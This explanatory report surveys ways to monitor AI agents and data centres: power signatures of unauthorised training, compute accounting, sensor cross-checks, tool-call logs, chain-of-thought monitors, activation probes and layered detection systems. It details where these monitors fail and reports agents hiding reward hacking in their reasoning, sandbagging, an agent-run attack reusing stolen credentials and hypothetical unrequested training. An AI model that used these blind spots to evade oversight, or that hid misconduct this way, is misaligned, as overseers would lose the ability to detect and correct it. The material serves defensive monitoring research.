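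The monitor needs a complete and accurate recording of normal work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the GPU sat idle, which any operator would notice. Other faults in the recording made the monitor miss training without raising any alarm on permitted work. Deliberately running some training to check that the alarm sounds exposes some of these silent faults, but not all.

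Putting a probe on every chip requires a lot of equipment. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines what a single meter on a whole building could detect. When many GPUs train one model together, they alternate between calculating, at high power, and exchanging results, at lower power, roughly once per second. Inference has no such regular cycle, because requests join and leave the batch at every step. In practice, the frequency of the training cycle drifts as chips overheat or network links become congested, so a test for one fixed frequency loses track of it. The paper instead uses a method from sonar that follows a tone as its frequency changes.

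In five-minute samples, this method found at least 96% of the training runs that operators did not try to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter must take at least two readings per second. However, all the data came from a simulation in which the main workload accounted for 90% of the AI power behind the meter, so the result is little evidence of how well the method would detect a small job in a busy building. The researchers also note that the method detects a periodic schedule rather than training itself, so other machinery with a similar cycle will set it off.

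In three of these four studies, detection fell against some operators who deliberately disguised their training.

### Network traffic, performance counters and emissions

Network equipment already produces a lot of telemetry. *An End-to-End Assurance Framework for AI/ML Workloads in Datacenters* (2025) describes a system that collects sampled packets, interface statistics and queue counters from switches and network cards. The system combines this data with logs to map traffic to individual applications. An operator needs that mapping because a total for the whole building can't show which of several hundred jobs sent the data.

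A sensor's position determines what it covers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device at the edge of a data centre, on every link to the outside world, and treats 100 gigabits per second as a typical link capacity. The device would help stop someone from removing the results of undeclared work, but it would not directly prevent the work. Further taps on the internal network could capture the data that chips exchange while they compute.

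It is less clear how well network traffic identifies a type of workload. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of classifying a server's activity from the communication between its chips as "medium". It notes that training and inference both benefit from dividing work among the chips in a server, so the communication pattern may not distinguish the two. No published network experiment seems to report an accuracy figure comparable to those for power. For an operator monitoring an agent, the destination of the traffic is probably more useful than its pattern, since a firewall can compare each address with a short list of permitted ones.

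Performance counters record low-level events inside a processor, such as calculations and memory accesses. They give more detail than a power meter, but collecting them can slow a job considerably. Rahman and Tajdari describe WAVE, a system that used 24 counters to identify families of inference workloads with 87–93% accuracy. Its measuring tool, which Nvidia designed for debugging, added 1,200–5,300% to the running time, so a one-hour job would take between 13 and 54 hours. An operator could use such a tool to investigate a suspicious job but not to monitor every job continuously.

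Electromagnetic sensors pick up the fields that chips and cables emit as their current changes. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work that used these emissions to detect abnormal program execution on small embedded devices, and other work that used magnetic signals to detect unauthorised cryptocurrency mining on GPUs. Researchers have also recovered the architecture of neural networks from physical signals. A sensor that can identify a workload may therefore also expose the workload owner's secrets, so the operator has to protect the recordings as carefully as the model.

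### Proposals for checking AI data centres

The power studies grew out of a debate about how one government could check another's promises on AI. Shavit (2023) made an early three-part proposal in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla was a language model from DeepMind). Firmware on each AI chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The developer would keep enough records to prove to an inspector how training had produced those weights. Finally, someone would monitor the chip supply chain so that nobody could stockpile large numbers of untracked chips.

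That design relies on the chips to report on themselves. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six layers of verification, and only the first relies on the chips in this way. They intend the layers to be largely independent, so that a weakness in one need not defeat the others.

| Layer | How it would work | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Each chip keeps signed records of its work | Some features, in commercial chips with a mixed security record; a limited open-source version of the signed records |
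| Network taps | Separate devices copy data that chips exchange, for comparison with declared work | Proposals; the taps and the analysis both need development |
| Analogue sensors | Meters record power and other physical signals; trusted computers check that declared work accounts for them | Experiments on single chips; simulations of whole buildings |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Programmes in other fields, such as financial regulation |
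| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Precedents, with unclear effectiveness |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather their own evidence | Precedents, with unclear effectiveness |

Baker and colleagues expect that it will remain possible to circumvent the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which concerns secure devices that would check an AI chip's work against agreed rules, mentions a prototype that uses high-resolution power measurements. The single-GPU experiments of 2026 add evidence that the basic signal exists. But nobody appears to have demonstrated the full arrangement in a working data centre, with sensors that both sides trust and a method for checking the declared work.

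The analogue layer rests on what Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. An inspector estimates how much computing took place and checks that the declared jobs add up to nearly all of it. They offer three ways to do this:

- Count the hours for which the chips were active, and compare them with the hours that the declared jobs would need if the operator ran them efficiently.
- Estimate the number of operations from power and other measurements, and compare it with the number that the declared jobs need.
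- Check that the physical signature of each chip's activity matches a declared job.

The second method is harder than it looks. The number of operations *N* between two times is

*N* = ∫ *P*(*t*) · *e*(*t*) d*t*,

where *P* is the power in watts and *e* is the number of operations that the chip performs per joule of energy. A meter supplies *P*, but *e* depends on the type of calculation, the amount of memory traffic, the clock speed and the temperature. A 30% error in *e* produces a 30% error in *N*, however good the meter is. Chips also differ greatly in how busy they are. By Baker and colleagues' account, their utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%. The third method avoids this conversion, and Kimpson's monitor is close to a small version of it.

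These proposals concern thousands of chips running for months. An operator who suspects an agent of starting one unauthorised job has to find something much smaller. But unlike a foreign inspector, the operator owns the building, can put a meter anywhere, and has the schedule of legitimate jobs.

### A worked example: balancing the power

Take the invented data hall again, whose servers draw 1 MW. From the job schedule, the operator predicts a load of 1.00 MW for the next hour and compares it with the meter. The meter has an error of 1%, and the prediction has an error of 2%. (Both figures are standard deviations, the usual measure of a typical error.) If the two errors are independent, they combine as

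√(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.2%,

or about 22 kW.

Suppose the meter reads 1.12 MW. The 12% excess is more than five standard deviations, so chance error in the meter and the model is very unlikely to explain it. Something in the hall is using power that the schedule doesn't account for.

Suppose someone starts an unscheduled job on eight accelerators (chips specialised for AI work, such as GPUs), which together draw 8 kW. The job adds 0.8% to the hall's load, or about a third of a standard deviation, so the operator has no chance of noticing it in the hall's reading. The same 8 kW adds 20% to the reading on a 40 kW rack's meter.

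| Meter | Expected load | Combined error (2.2%) | 8 kW as a share of the load | 8 kW in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hall | 1,000 kW | 22 kW | 0.8% | 0.4 |
| Large rack | 200 kW | 4.5 kW | 4% | 1.8 |
| Small rack | 40 kW | 0.9 kW | 20% | 8.9 |

The table has a row for a 200 kW rack because racks now draw more power. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) reports that a rack of Nvidia's recent Vera Rubin NVL72 system draws between 190 and 230 kW. A meter on such a rack no longer isolates eight accelerators, so the operator needs a meter on each server. According to Baker and colleagues, another reason to measure close to the chips is that a meter further away also records the power used by cooling equipment and other machinery, which someone then has to estimate and subtract. Measuring close to the chips requires more equipment, however. A few standard meters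 can cover a building, while precise readings from thousands of individual chips may require changes to the design of the servers.

Averaging many readings from the single meter reduces only the errors that are independent from one reading to the next, and much of the error probably persists. If all the errors were independent, averaging 100 readings would shrink the combined error to about 0.22%, and 8 kW would stand out at 3.6 standard deviations. But a meter that reads 1% high will do so all day. The prediction can also drift with the weather. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's observation that its training speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day. Comparing today's reading with yesterday's removes a constant meter error, but it doesn't help if the unscheduled job was already running yesterday.

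The assumed 2% prediction error may be optimistic. Large training jobs hold a fairly steady load for days or months, but inference load varies with how many people send requests. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites earlier work in cloud data centres, which found that training leaves only about 3% of headroom below the servers' rated power, because many chips peak together, compared with about 21% for inference. In a hall that mainly serves requests, an extra 8 kW could easily be mistaken for a normal rise in demand.

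The operator can also estimate the load from the temperature of the cooling water. At the plant's flow of 24 litres per second, an extra 120 kW warms the water by a further 1.2 °C, which an ordinary thermometer can detect. An extra 8 kW adds only 0.08 °C, too little for many thermometers. This check is independent of the electricity meter, so it can reveal a faulty meter or an unmetered cable, but like the meter, it misses small loads. Both checks measure only the total load, so neither can detect the accelerators switching to different work at the same power. Detecting that requires the signal's shape, which the workload classifiers use.

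### Sentinels and digital twins

When an agent controls physical devices, sensors can inform a decision before the agent's command takes effect. Kumi, Lomotey and Deters (2025), in *Using Sentinels and Digital Twins to Secure Agentic AI in IoT Systems*, propose a design with two parts. Sentinels are small programs that run in the agent's environment and enforce rules on its actions. Their digital signatures help to reveal tampering. Digital twins are software models that the system keeps synchronized with the real devices, and they stand between the agent and those devices.

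In the cooling plant, the design might work as follows when the agent tries to close the main valve to flush a filter. The sentinel requires the agent to state its goal (a clean filter), its plan, and the reason for this step, and checks the action against the plant's safety rules. The request then goes to the digital twin, which holds the latest readings for the valve and the standby pump. If the pump is off, the operator's rule can make the twin reject the request. If the pump is running, the twin sends the command and locks the valve so no other script can move it during the flush.

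Kumi and colleagues' locks expire after a limited time, even if the agent has stalled, which would help with the 10-minute override rule. Their design also lets a task reserve capacity. The plant could reserve 24 litres per second for the servers, and the twin would then reject any combination of maintenance jobs that left them less.

Kumi and colleagues tested the design on a smart-home system that balances energy cost against comfort. They report that it effectively handled contradictory goals and actions that interfered with each other, and that the whole process took less than a second. That delay would be acceptable for the plant's valves but too long for stopping a fast robot arm near a person. The results concern conflicts that the designers anticipated, so they don't show how often the design would catch an unfamiliar failure.

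The twin depends on its sensors. If the pump's sensor sticks at "running", the twin will approve a command that stops the water. The agent's stated justification doesn't solve this problem, because the agent may have relied on the same reading. The operator needs a way to detect when a sensor is wrong.

### Cross-checking neighbouring sensors

Operators can check sensors by comparing each one with its neighbours. If a cooling pump speeds up, the flow should rise and the water leaving the servers should get cooler. A flow reading that stays the same might be plausible by itself, but it doesn't fit with a faster pump and cooler water. The mismatch gives the operator a reason to investigate, though it can't show which sensor is wrong or whether the pipe has burst.

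*SeniorSentry* (Nandikotkur, 2023), a master's thesis from the University of Victoria, applied this idea to smart homes for older people. The method tests sensors, not an AI, but an operator could use it on the sensors that an agent or a digital twin relies on. Nandikotkur put two temperature, two humidity and two air-quality sensors in a laboratory. In normal use, their readings were closely related. On one day, for example, a temperature sensor and its neighbouring humidity sensor had a correlation of −0.97, where −1 would mean that one reading always fell in exact proportion as the other rose.

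The detector calculates two numbers for each of the 15 pairs of sensors from a window of consecutive readings. The first is the correlation, which captures straight-line relationships. The second is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one reading reduces uncertainty about the other, even if the relationship is curved. A machine-learning classifier then uses these 30 numbers to label the window as normal or anomalous. On the laboratory data, the method reached a detection rate of 89.47% with no false alarms.

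There are several reasons why a real plant might not get the same result.

The data came from six sensors in one room, which reported every 30 seconds over six days in September 2022. In a plant, seasons, maintenance and equipment changes can each alter the normal relationships between sensors. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes more generally that evidence for one configuration doesn't automatically hold after a material change.

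Nandikotkur also created the anomalies himself, some by simulating network attacks and others by adjusting sensors to extreme settings or disconnecting their wires. The classifier learned from labelled examples of the same kinds of anomaly, so the test shows that it can recognise more of them. He warns that his anomalies may not cover the full range of real faults, and says they leave out gradual sensor drift and network delays.

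The absence of false alarms is weaker evidence of a low false-alarm rate than it sounds. The data contained 8,550 normal readings, enough for at most 570 non-overlapping windows of 15 readings. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of 0.5% would have about a 6% chance of getting through all of them without a false alarm. Anomalies also made up 23% of the readings, compared with one session in 10,000 at the cooling plant.

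Cross-checks between sensors can also miss constant errors, because the correlation between two sensors stays the same if one always reads 20 degrees too high. The thesis's examples of normal data may contain such an error. They include temperatures between 44 and 50 degrees, which would be implausible for an occupied laboratory in either Celsius or Fahrenheit, although the sensors may instead have been close to something hot. An operator who needs to know the actual temperature, as the cooling plant's operator must, should therefore combine cross-checks with limits on each reading and regular calibration.

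Neighbouring sensors can also fail together. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that redundant components may share software, communication links, calibration or power supplies. All six of Nandikotkur's sensors sent their readings to the same machine. If a fault there froze every reading at once, the readings could still agree with each other after the situation had changed.

### What the readings leave open

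Even accurate sensors can't distinguish causes that produce the same readings. Suppose the meter on the 40 kW rack shows the extra 8 kW, and a classifier correctly identifies the work as training. The current in the cable could be the same whether an engineer is running an approved test but forgot to schedule it, or the agent is training a model that nobody asked for.

Physical sensors show activity but seldom its purpose. For example, a position sensor can establish that the main valve closed at 14:03. To find out why, the operator has to know which program sent the command, who or what started that program, and what the agent had read beforehand.

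## Monitoring logs, reasoning text and internal activations

A position sensor can show that the main valve closed at 14:03, but the operator needs software records to find out why. Tool-call logs record what the agent did. The chain of thought is the text the model wrote while deciding what to do, and activations are the numbers the model computed internally as it wrote. Activations may hold the most information about the agent's reasons, but they are the hardest of these signals to interpret, and only whoever runs the model can collect them.

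### Records of tool calls

An agent acts by calling tools, which are functions that read a file, query a sensor, run a script or send a command. A useful log records the time, the session, the tool, the arguments (the details of the request) and the result. In the invented cooling plant, the log for one session might look like this:

| Time | Tool | Arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:01:07 | Read document | Filter maintenance guide | Three pages returned |
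| 14:01:52 | Read sensor | Standby pump speed | 98% of normal |
| 14:02:40 | Write file | Filter-flushing script | Saved |
| 14:02:58 | Run script | Filter-flushing script | Started |
| 14:03:00 | Set valve | Main valve, close | Closed |

The engineer can now see that the agent wrote a script, that the script probably closed the valve, and that the agent had checked the pump about a minute earlier. The log also has an entry for the maintenance guide, so the engineer would know where to look if an intruder had planted instructions there.

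The software that carries out each tool call should write the log, because an agent's own report that it checked a pump, for example, may be wrong. Even an accurate log can miss actions, because a script the agent runs can open network connections and change files without making any further tool calls. The operator therefore also needs records from the network and the operating system. The log also doesn't show why the agent chose an action, such as flushing a filter.

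Some abnormal behaviour is visible only across many log entries. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. A monitor that checks each request separately might flag none of them. To connect the requests, the operator has to keep logs after each session ends and record which agent started which.

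### The chain of thought

The chain of thought can help distinguish causes that look identical in a log. Just before the plant's script contacted an outside address, for example, the model might have written that it was downloading a valve update from the manufacturer, which suggests a mistyped address. Or it might have written that the plant's computers were too slow and that it would find others to use, which suggests it was pursuing something nobody had asked for.

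People can't read the reasoning from 10,000 sessions a day, so operators use another language model to review it. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, describes an early system in which a monitor built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking model analysed the agent's tool use and reasoning after each session ended, and sent suspicious cases to people.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that models that reason in human language give developers an unusual opportunity, because a monitor can search the text for an intention to misbehave. On hard enough tasks, a model needs to write down its intermediate steps, since the text serves as its working memory. Models also tend to reason in writing when they don't strictly need to, but further training could remove this habit. They therefore call the opportunity fragile and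 recommend using it alongside other safety methods.

Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that a monitor does not need the written reasoning to be completely faithful. They are responding to the common objection that this reasoning may not accurately show how the model reached its decision. They define monitorability as whether a monitor can predict a particular property of an agent's behaviour from its reasoning. For example, a model doing long multiplication may leave out the step 2 × 2 = 4, but a monitor that can fill in that step can still follow the calculation.

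This reply seems right for omissions that the monitor can fill in. It doesn't help when the model leaves out the fact that would reveal the problem, or when the text contains that fact in a form the monitor can't understand. Guan and colleagues count both as failures of monitorability.

Researchers have measured monitorability partly by experiment. They ran a model 30 times on an unchanged problem, then 30 times after a change meant to alter the model's behaviour, such as adding a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the behaviour appears in a share *p*₀ of the ordinary runs and *p*₁ of the changed runs, the estimated effect is *p*₁ − *p*₀. They then checked how well a monitor could identify the behaviour from the reasoning. Their score rewards a monitor both for detecting the behaviour and for not flagging runs without it, so a monitor that flags everything scores badly.

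Small samples can make these scores misleading. In a test of sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability, monitorability appeared to fall late in a training run. But by then the model was rarely sandbagging, and the score mostly reflected chance differences between runs. Guan and colleagues now use 60% of the runs to decide whether a problem shows a real effect, and calculate the score from the other 40%. With this correction, too few problems qualified after about 600 training steps for them to report a score. So a fall in measured monitorability doesn't necessarily mean a model has started to hide its reasoning.

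Monitorability can differ between models. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, then its flagship model, was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. An operator who upgrades an agent's model therefore can't assume that the old reasoning monitor will work as well as before. Developers have to measure monitorability again for each model, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company does so during training and before deployment.

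### Why developers avoid penalising the reasoning

A developer who finds evidence of cheating in a model's reasoning may want to penalise it during training. But the model can avoid the penalty either by no longer cheating or by cheating without writing about it.

Suppose that honest attempts at a hard task earn an average reward of 0.3, and that cheating earns 1 because the automatic tests don't detect it. The developer subtracts 1 whenever a monitor flags the reasoning. If the monitor flags 90% of the cheating that the model mentions in its reasoning, open cheating averages only 0.1, less than honest work. But if the monitor flags only 10% of the cheating that the model doesn't mention, silent cheating averages 0.9. Training reinforces the behavior that earns the most reward among those the model tries, so in this example it could teach the model to hide its cheating.

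According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI has observed agents that kept exploiting their rewards while hiding it in their reasoning. When a misalignment monitor flags a training sample, OpenAI therefore leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the sample in training. Guan and colleagues describe the general aim as avoiding strong optimisation pressure directly on the chain of thought.

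If the sample earned its reward by cheating, the policy of leaving the reward alone may reinforce the cheating. The developer can instead repair the task so that cheating no longer earns reward, which removes the incentive without penalising what the model wrote. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that the company tracks misalignment flags across training steps to investigate how training contributes to the behaviour and to decide whether to change course. If developers keep whichever version produces the fewest flags, they could still favour models that reveal less, but this pressure is probably much weaker than the pressure from penalising every flagged sample.

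### How an activation probe works

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each of its layers, it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads these numbers and estimates whether a given pattern is present. The simplest type works as follows:

1. The probe takes the activations *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ for one token from a chosen layer.
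2. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results, and adds a constant *b*.
3. It passes the total through the logistic function, which converts any number into a value between 0 and 1.

In symbols,

*p* = σ(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Suppose a toy model has three activations per token, the probe's weights are 1.2, 0.4 and 0.8, and *b* is −0.8. For a token with activations 0.5, −1.0 and 2.0, the total is 0.6 − 0.4 + 1.6 − 0.8 = 1.0, and the probe returns 0.73. For a token with activations −0.5, 1.0 and −1.0, the total is −1.8, and the probe returns 0.14. A real model has thousands of activations per layer, but the calculation is the same.

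To set the probe's weights, the developer collects texts labelled by whether they contain the pattern, runs the model on them, and records the activations. An algorithm then adjusts the weights until the probe's outputs match the labels as closely as possible.

The probe must also combine its scores for individual tokens into one score for the whole text, for example by averaging them before the last step. The system flags the text if that score exceeds a threshold.

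Probes need little extra computation because the model has already calculated the activations. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe reading all the layers of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations, roughly 21,000 times as many.

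A probe produces a score but no explanation of what the model was doing. Developers also have to train a new probe for each model, because the same activation can mean something different in another model. An operator who rents a model over the internet usually can't see its activations, so only the provider can run the probe.

### Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's results

Two papers from January 2026 tested probes as a first filter. Both concern people who ask a chatbot for dangerous help, not agents that stray from their tasks.

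Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their main difficulty was with long prompts. A simple probe that averaged its scores over the whole text missed 99% of the attack requests placed in very long prompts. That isn't surprising, since 100 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 carry only about 0.01% of the weight in the average.

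The probe they selected instead calculates a weighted average within each window of 10 tokens and takes the highest result, which reduced the miss rate on long prompts to 3%. Taking a maximum risks more false alarms on long texts, because a high score anywhere in the text can trigger one. Another of their designs based on maximums flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. Training on long prompts would also have worked, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Length matters even more for agents, whose sessions can run for hours.

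Kramár and colleagues then combined the selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier. The system accepted the probe's answer if its score was very low or very high, and sent the uncertain cases in between to Flash.

| Classifier | Weighted error on test data |
|---|---|
| Selected probe alone | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 2.04% |
| Probe, with about 8% of cases sent to Flash | Lower than either alone |

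The probe alone used less than a ten-thousandth of the computation of a language-model classifier. But the error bars are wide, so the ranking of methods with similar scores is uncertain. The single percentage also doesn't show the large differences between types of request, partly because it weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The selected probe missed 26% of the attacks that developed over several conversation turns, compared with 14% for Flash. This may be the more relevant result for monitoring agents, because their work consists of many turns.

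In Anthropic's system, Cunningham and colleagues use a probe to monitor every exchange while the model writes its answer. If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a separate classifier built on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 also evaluates the exchange. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. Combining them helped because their mistakes tended to differ more than those of two separate classifiers.

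Training a probe to judge unfinished answers took some care because the labels applied to whole exchanges, and a harmful exchange can begin with the same innocent question as a harmless one. A standard training method would push the probe towards a score of 50% on that shared opening, even though nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token couldn't trigger a flag, and gave the most weight in training to the places where the probe was most confident of harm. The probe could then score the opening as harmless without being penalised for what came later.

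The system ran on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from 1 December 2025, with blocking turned off. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the full system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic. In about 1,700 hours of attempts to break the system, testers found one serious weakness. These results are strong, but the system was trained for a narrow subject: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Detecting that an agent is exceeding its instructions would mean learning a much less specific pattern.

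There is some evidence that probes can also detect misconduct by agents. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking (earning a reward without doing the intended task). Goodfire's researchers built probes that detect this signal in real time. The company sells tools for examining models' internals, so an independent replication would be valuable.

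### Why operators put monitors in layers

An accurate monitor may cost too much to run on every session. A layered system therefore checks every session with a cheaper, less accurate monitor and runs the expensive one only on the sessions that the cheaper one flags.

Anthropic's figures show how the savings arise. Before the company used probes, its first layer was a small language model that cost about a third as much as the second layer. It passed on about 10% of the traffic. If running the second layer on everything costs 1 unit, that design costs

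1/3 + 10% × 1 ≈ 0.43 units,

and the first layer accounts for 77% of the total. A probe costs almost nothing, so passing on 5.5% of the traffic costs about 0.055 units. That is an eightfold saving, which agrees with the reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

In a layered monitor, a session dismissed by the first layer never reaches the others. If the first layer forwards 95% of abnormal sessions and the second detects 90% of those, the system detects 85.5%, and no improvement to the second layer can raise the total above 95%. Builders therefore tune the first layer to flag too many sessions rather than too few.

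OpenAI published its design on 29 October 2026, in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). It has four layers, numbered from zero:

| Layer | Evidence examined | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Activation probes | Patterns in the model's activations | Flagged activity goes to layer 1, with a random 5% of the rest |
| 1. Model-based reviewer | Recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use | Suspicious cases go to layer 2 |
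| 2. Investigating agent | The agent's wider history and the purpose of the task | Sensitive workloads go to layer 3; for others, this layer can alert staff |
| 3. Automated investigation | Network logs, system telemetry and past incidents | The security investigator decides whether to alert a person |

The random 5% exists because OpenAI is still evaluating whether its probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language report on the system. If the probes miss one kind of misconduct entirely and OpenAI samples whole sessions at random, the chance that at least one of *n* sessions with that misconduct reaches the reviewer is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 51% after 14 sessions and 95% after 59. The sample is therefore a good way to discover a recurring blind spot, but it gives little protection against a single catastrophic session.

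It also adds a lot of work for the reviewer. If a probe in the cooling plant flagged 5.5% of the 10,000 daily sessions, the reviewer would receive 550 flagged sessions and another 472 from the random sample.

Two kinds of traffic skip the probes and go directly to the reviewer: frontier reinforcement learning, in which OpenAI trains its most advanced models by rewarding successful behaviour, and internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. NDTV Profit attributes this to the sensitivity of the probes but doesn't explain further. The reviewer can catch misconduct in this traffic that the probes would miss, but OpenAI has to pay for it to check everything.

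For the same traffic, the reviewer runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to make room for new text. The second check is well timed because a summary may leave out details the reviewer needs. OpenAI is also moving towards checking at least every 30 minutes, which matters for agents that work for hours within one turn.

The investigating agent can read transcripts from before and after these summaries, reconstruct the order of events, and run code in an isolated environment to examine evidence. OpenAI uses separate investigators for security and for alignment. The security investigator looks for incidents that may require someone to intervene, such as an agent leaving its sandbox. The alignment investigator looks for behaviour worth studying even if it poses no immediate danger.

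The final layer automates the kind of comparison that the ROME team made by hand when it matched firewall alerts against its agent's traces. If an agent's transcript mentions only local files but the network log shows an outside connection, the mismatch is evidence that neither record provides alone. OpenAI applies this layer to internal Codex use, evaluations and reinforcement learning. In most cases, a person gets involved only after the automated layers have run.

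### Google's alternative

Google's Agent Anomaly Detection, which was in private preview in September 2026, also starts with a monitor that uses little compute. According to Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*, a statistical pass scans the logs and traces of every monitored agent for unusual sessions. A language model then reviews those sessions in depth, and a further layer can examine individual tool calls if needed.

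In Google's example, a user asks an inventory agent to show 100 items at a time. The agent calls its listing tool repeatedly, starting further down the catalogue each time, until it has retrieved everything. No call produces an error or explicitly breaks a policy. The statistical pass flags the session because the calls are numerous and repetitive, and the language model identifies the pattern as systematic scraping (bulk copying of data). The system rates the finding as critical, with a probability of 95%, and recommends measures such as limiting how often that user can call the tool.

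Google's design differs from OpenAI's mainly in its first layer. Google's statistical pass needs no access to activations, so nobody has to train a probe for each model. It can also flag behaviour for which nobody has labelled examples. But it will tend to miss harmful actions that look statistically ordinary, such as a single command to close the wrong valve. It will also flag harmless work that is unusual. For example, an employee might retrieve the whole catalogue for an annual stocktake, and the language model could recognise that reason only if the session contained it.

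Both designs use a language model to interpret what the low-compute layer has flagged. An operator who can read activations could run both a probe and a statistical pass, and send any session that either one flags to the language model for review. This would probably miss fewer problems than either method alone, but it would require more reviews.

Google's system also depends on how the customer has set up the agent. It discovers an agent only if the customer has turned on tracing and logging and the telemetry includes the agent's inputs and outputs. It then doesn't analyse the agent until the customer enables it. A dashboard could therefore show no alerts because nobody had connected the company's riskiest agent. To check for this, the company needs a separate list of its agents.

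### Storage, delay and computing

Storage cost depends mostly on whether the operator keeps activations. Suppose each session in the cooling plant includes 50 tool calls and 200,000 tokens of text, and the model has 46 layers with 4,096 activations each.

| Record | Assumed size | Total per day for 10,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-call log | 2 kilobytes per call | 1 gigabyte |
| All text, including reasoning | 4 bytes per token | 8 gigabytes |
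| One probe score for every token | 2 bytes per token | 4 gigabytes |
| Activations from one layer | 8,192 bytes per token | 16 terabytes |
| Activations from all layers | 376,832 bytes per token | About 750 terabytes |

Weeks of the text would fit on an ordinary laptop, while the activations from all layers would fill dozens of large hard drives every day. It is more practical to run the probe while the model works and keep only its scores. Engineers then can't apply a better probe developed later to the earlier activations, because those weren't saved. If the operator has kept the exact text and the same version of the model, it can recalculate most of them by running the model on the text again.

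How much a monitor delays the system depends on whether it runs before or after each action. If a language-model reviewer takes 10 seconds per check, checking each of a session's 50 tool calls beforehand would add more than eight minutes. Google avoids this delay by running its detection asynchronously. The action may finish before the finding arrives, but the application can still use the finding to block later tool calls or stop a later turn.

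The cooling plant could combine the two approaches. Simple rules and probes are fast enough to check every command before it takes effect. A slower reviewer could examine routine work afterwards, but the agent would wait for approval before taking the few actions that are hard to undo. Closing the main valve is poorly suited to later review because the plant has only 30 seconds to start reopening it.

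The added computing varies greatly with the design. Kramár and colleagues note that monitoring every interaction with a second model as capable as the first could double the cost. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers added 23% to the computing needed to run the model, which is the source of the often-quoted overhead of more than 20%. Cunningham and colleagues report that their newest system needs only 3.5% as much computing as the previous generation of classifiers. If that generation also added about 23%, the new overhead would be about 0.8%. This estimate is rough because the classifiers used for the comparison may not have needed exactly as much computing as the 2025 system.

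Anthropic's 0.8% figure covers a filter for one narrow subject, so an operator should budget more than that for monitoring an agent. A reviewer that judges an agent's whole conduct has to read far more, especially if it rereads the entire session after every turn. For a session with 50 turns of 4,000 tokens each, that means processing 5.1 million tokens, over 25 times the length of the session. The operator can reduce this processing considerably by storing intermediate results, or by having the reviewer read mainly the recent conversation, as OpenAI's does, and leaving the full history to an investigator that runs much less often.

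### Records held by different companies

The calculations so far assume that one organisation has all the records. In practice, a cooling company might rent its model from an AI provider, run the agent on a cloud company's computers, and connect it to valves through a contractor's software. The AI provider has the activations and may show its customers only a summary of the reasoning. The cloud company has the network logs, and the contractor has the record of valve commands. None of them could reproduce the full comparison that OpenAI makes in its own systems.

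Even if the companies agree to share their records, someone has to match them, and timestamps may not be enough. If an agent makes a tool call every two seconds and two companies' clocks differ by five seconds, an engineer can't tell from the timestamps which call caused which connection. A shared session number, attached to every call and passed on to every tool, avoids the problem, but the companies have to agree on it before an incident.

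Confidentiality is another obstacle, because a complete record of an agent's work may include trade secrets and personal data. Many business customers want zero data retention, meaning the AI provider keeps no copy of what they send or receive. Without those records, the provider has difficulty detecting patterns that span several requests.

Anthropic launched Enterprise Frontier Safeguards as a public beta in November 2026 to try to solve this. According to Help Net Security, customers store the records in their own cloud environments, pay for the storage, and encrypt the records with their own keys. Automated systems analyse the conversations there. If they detect a possible threat, they create a report for the customer's security team that contains no prompts or responses. Anthropic's staff can't read the conversations.

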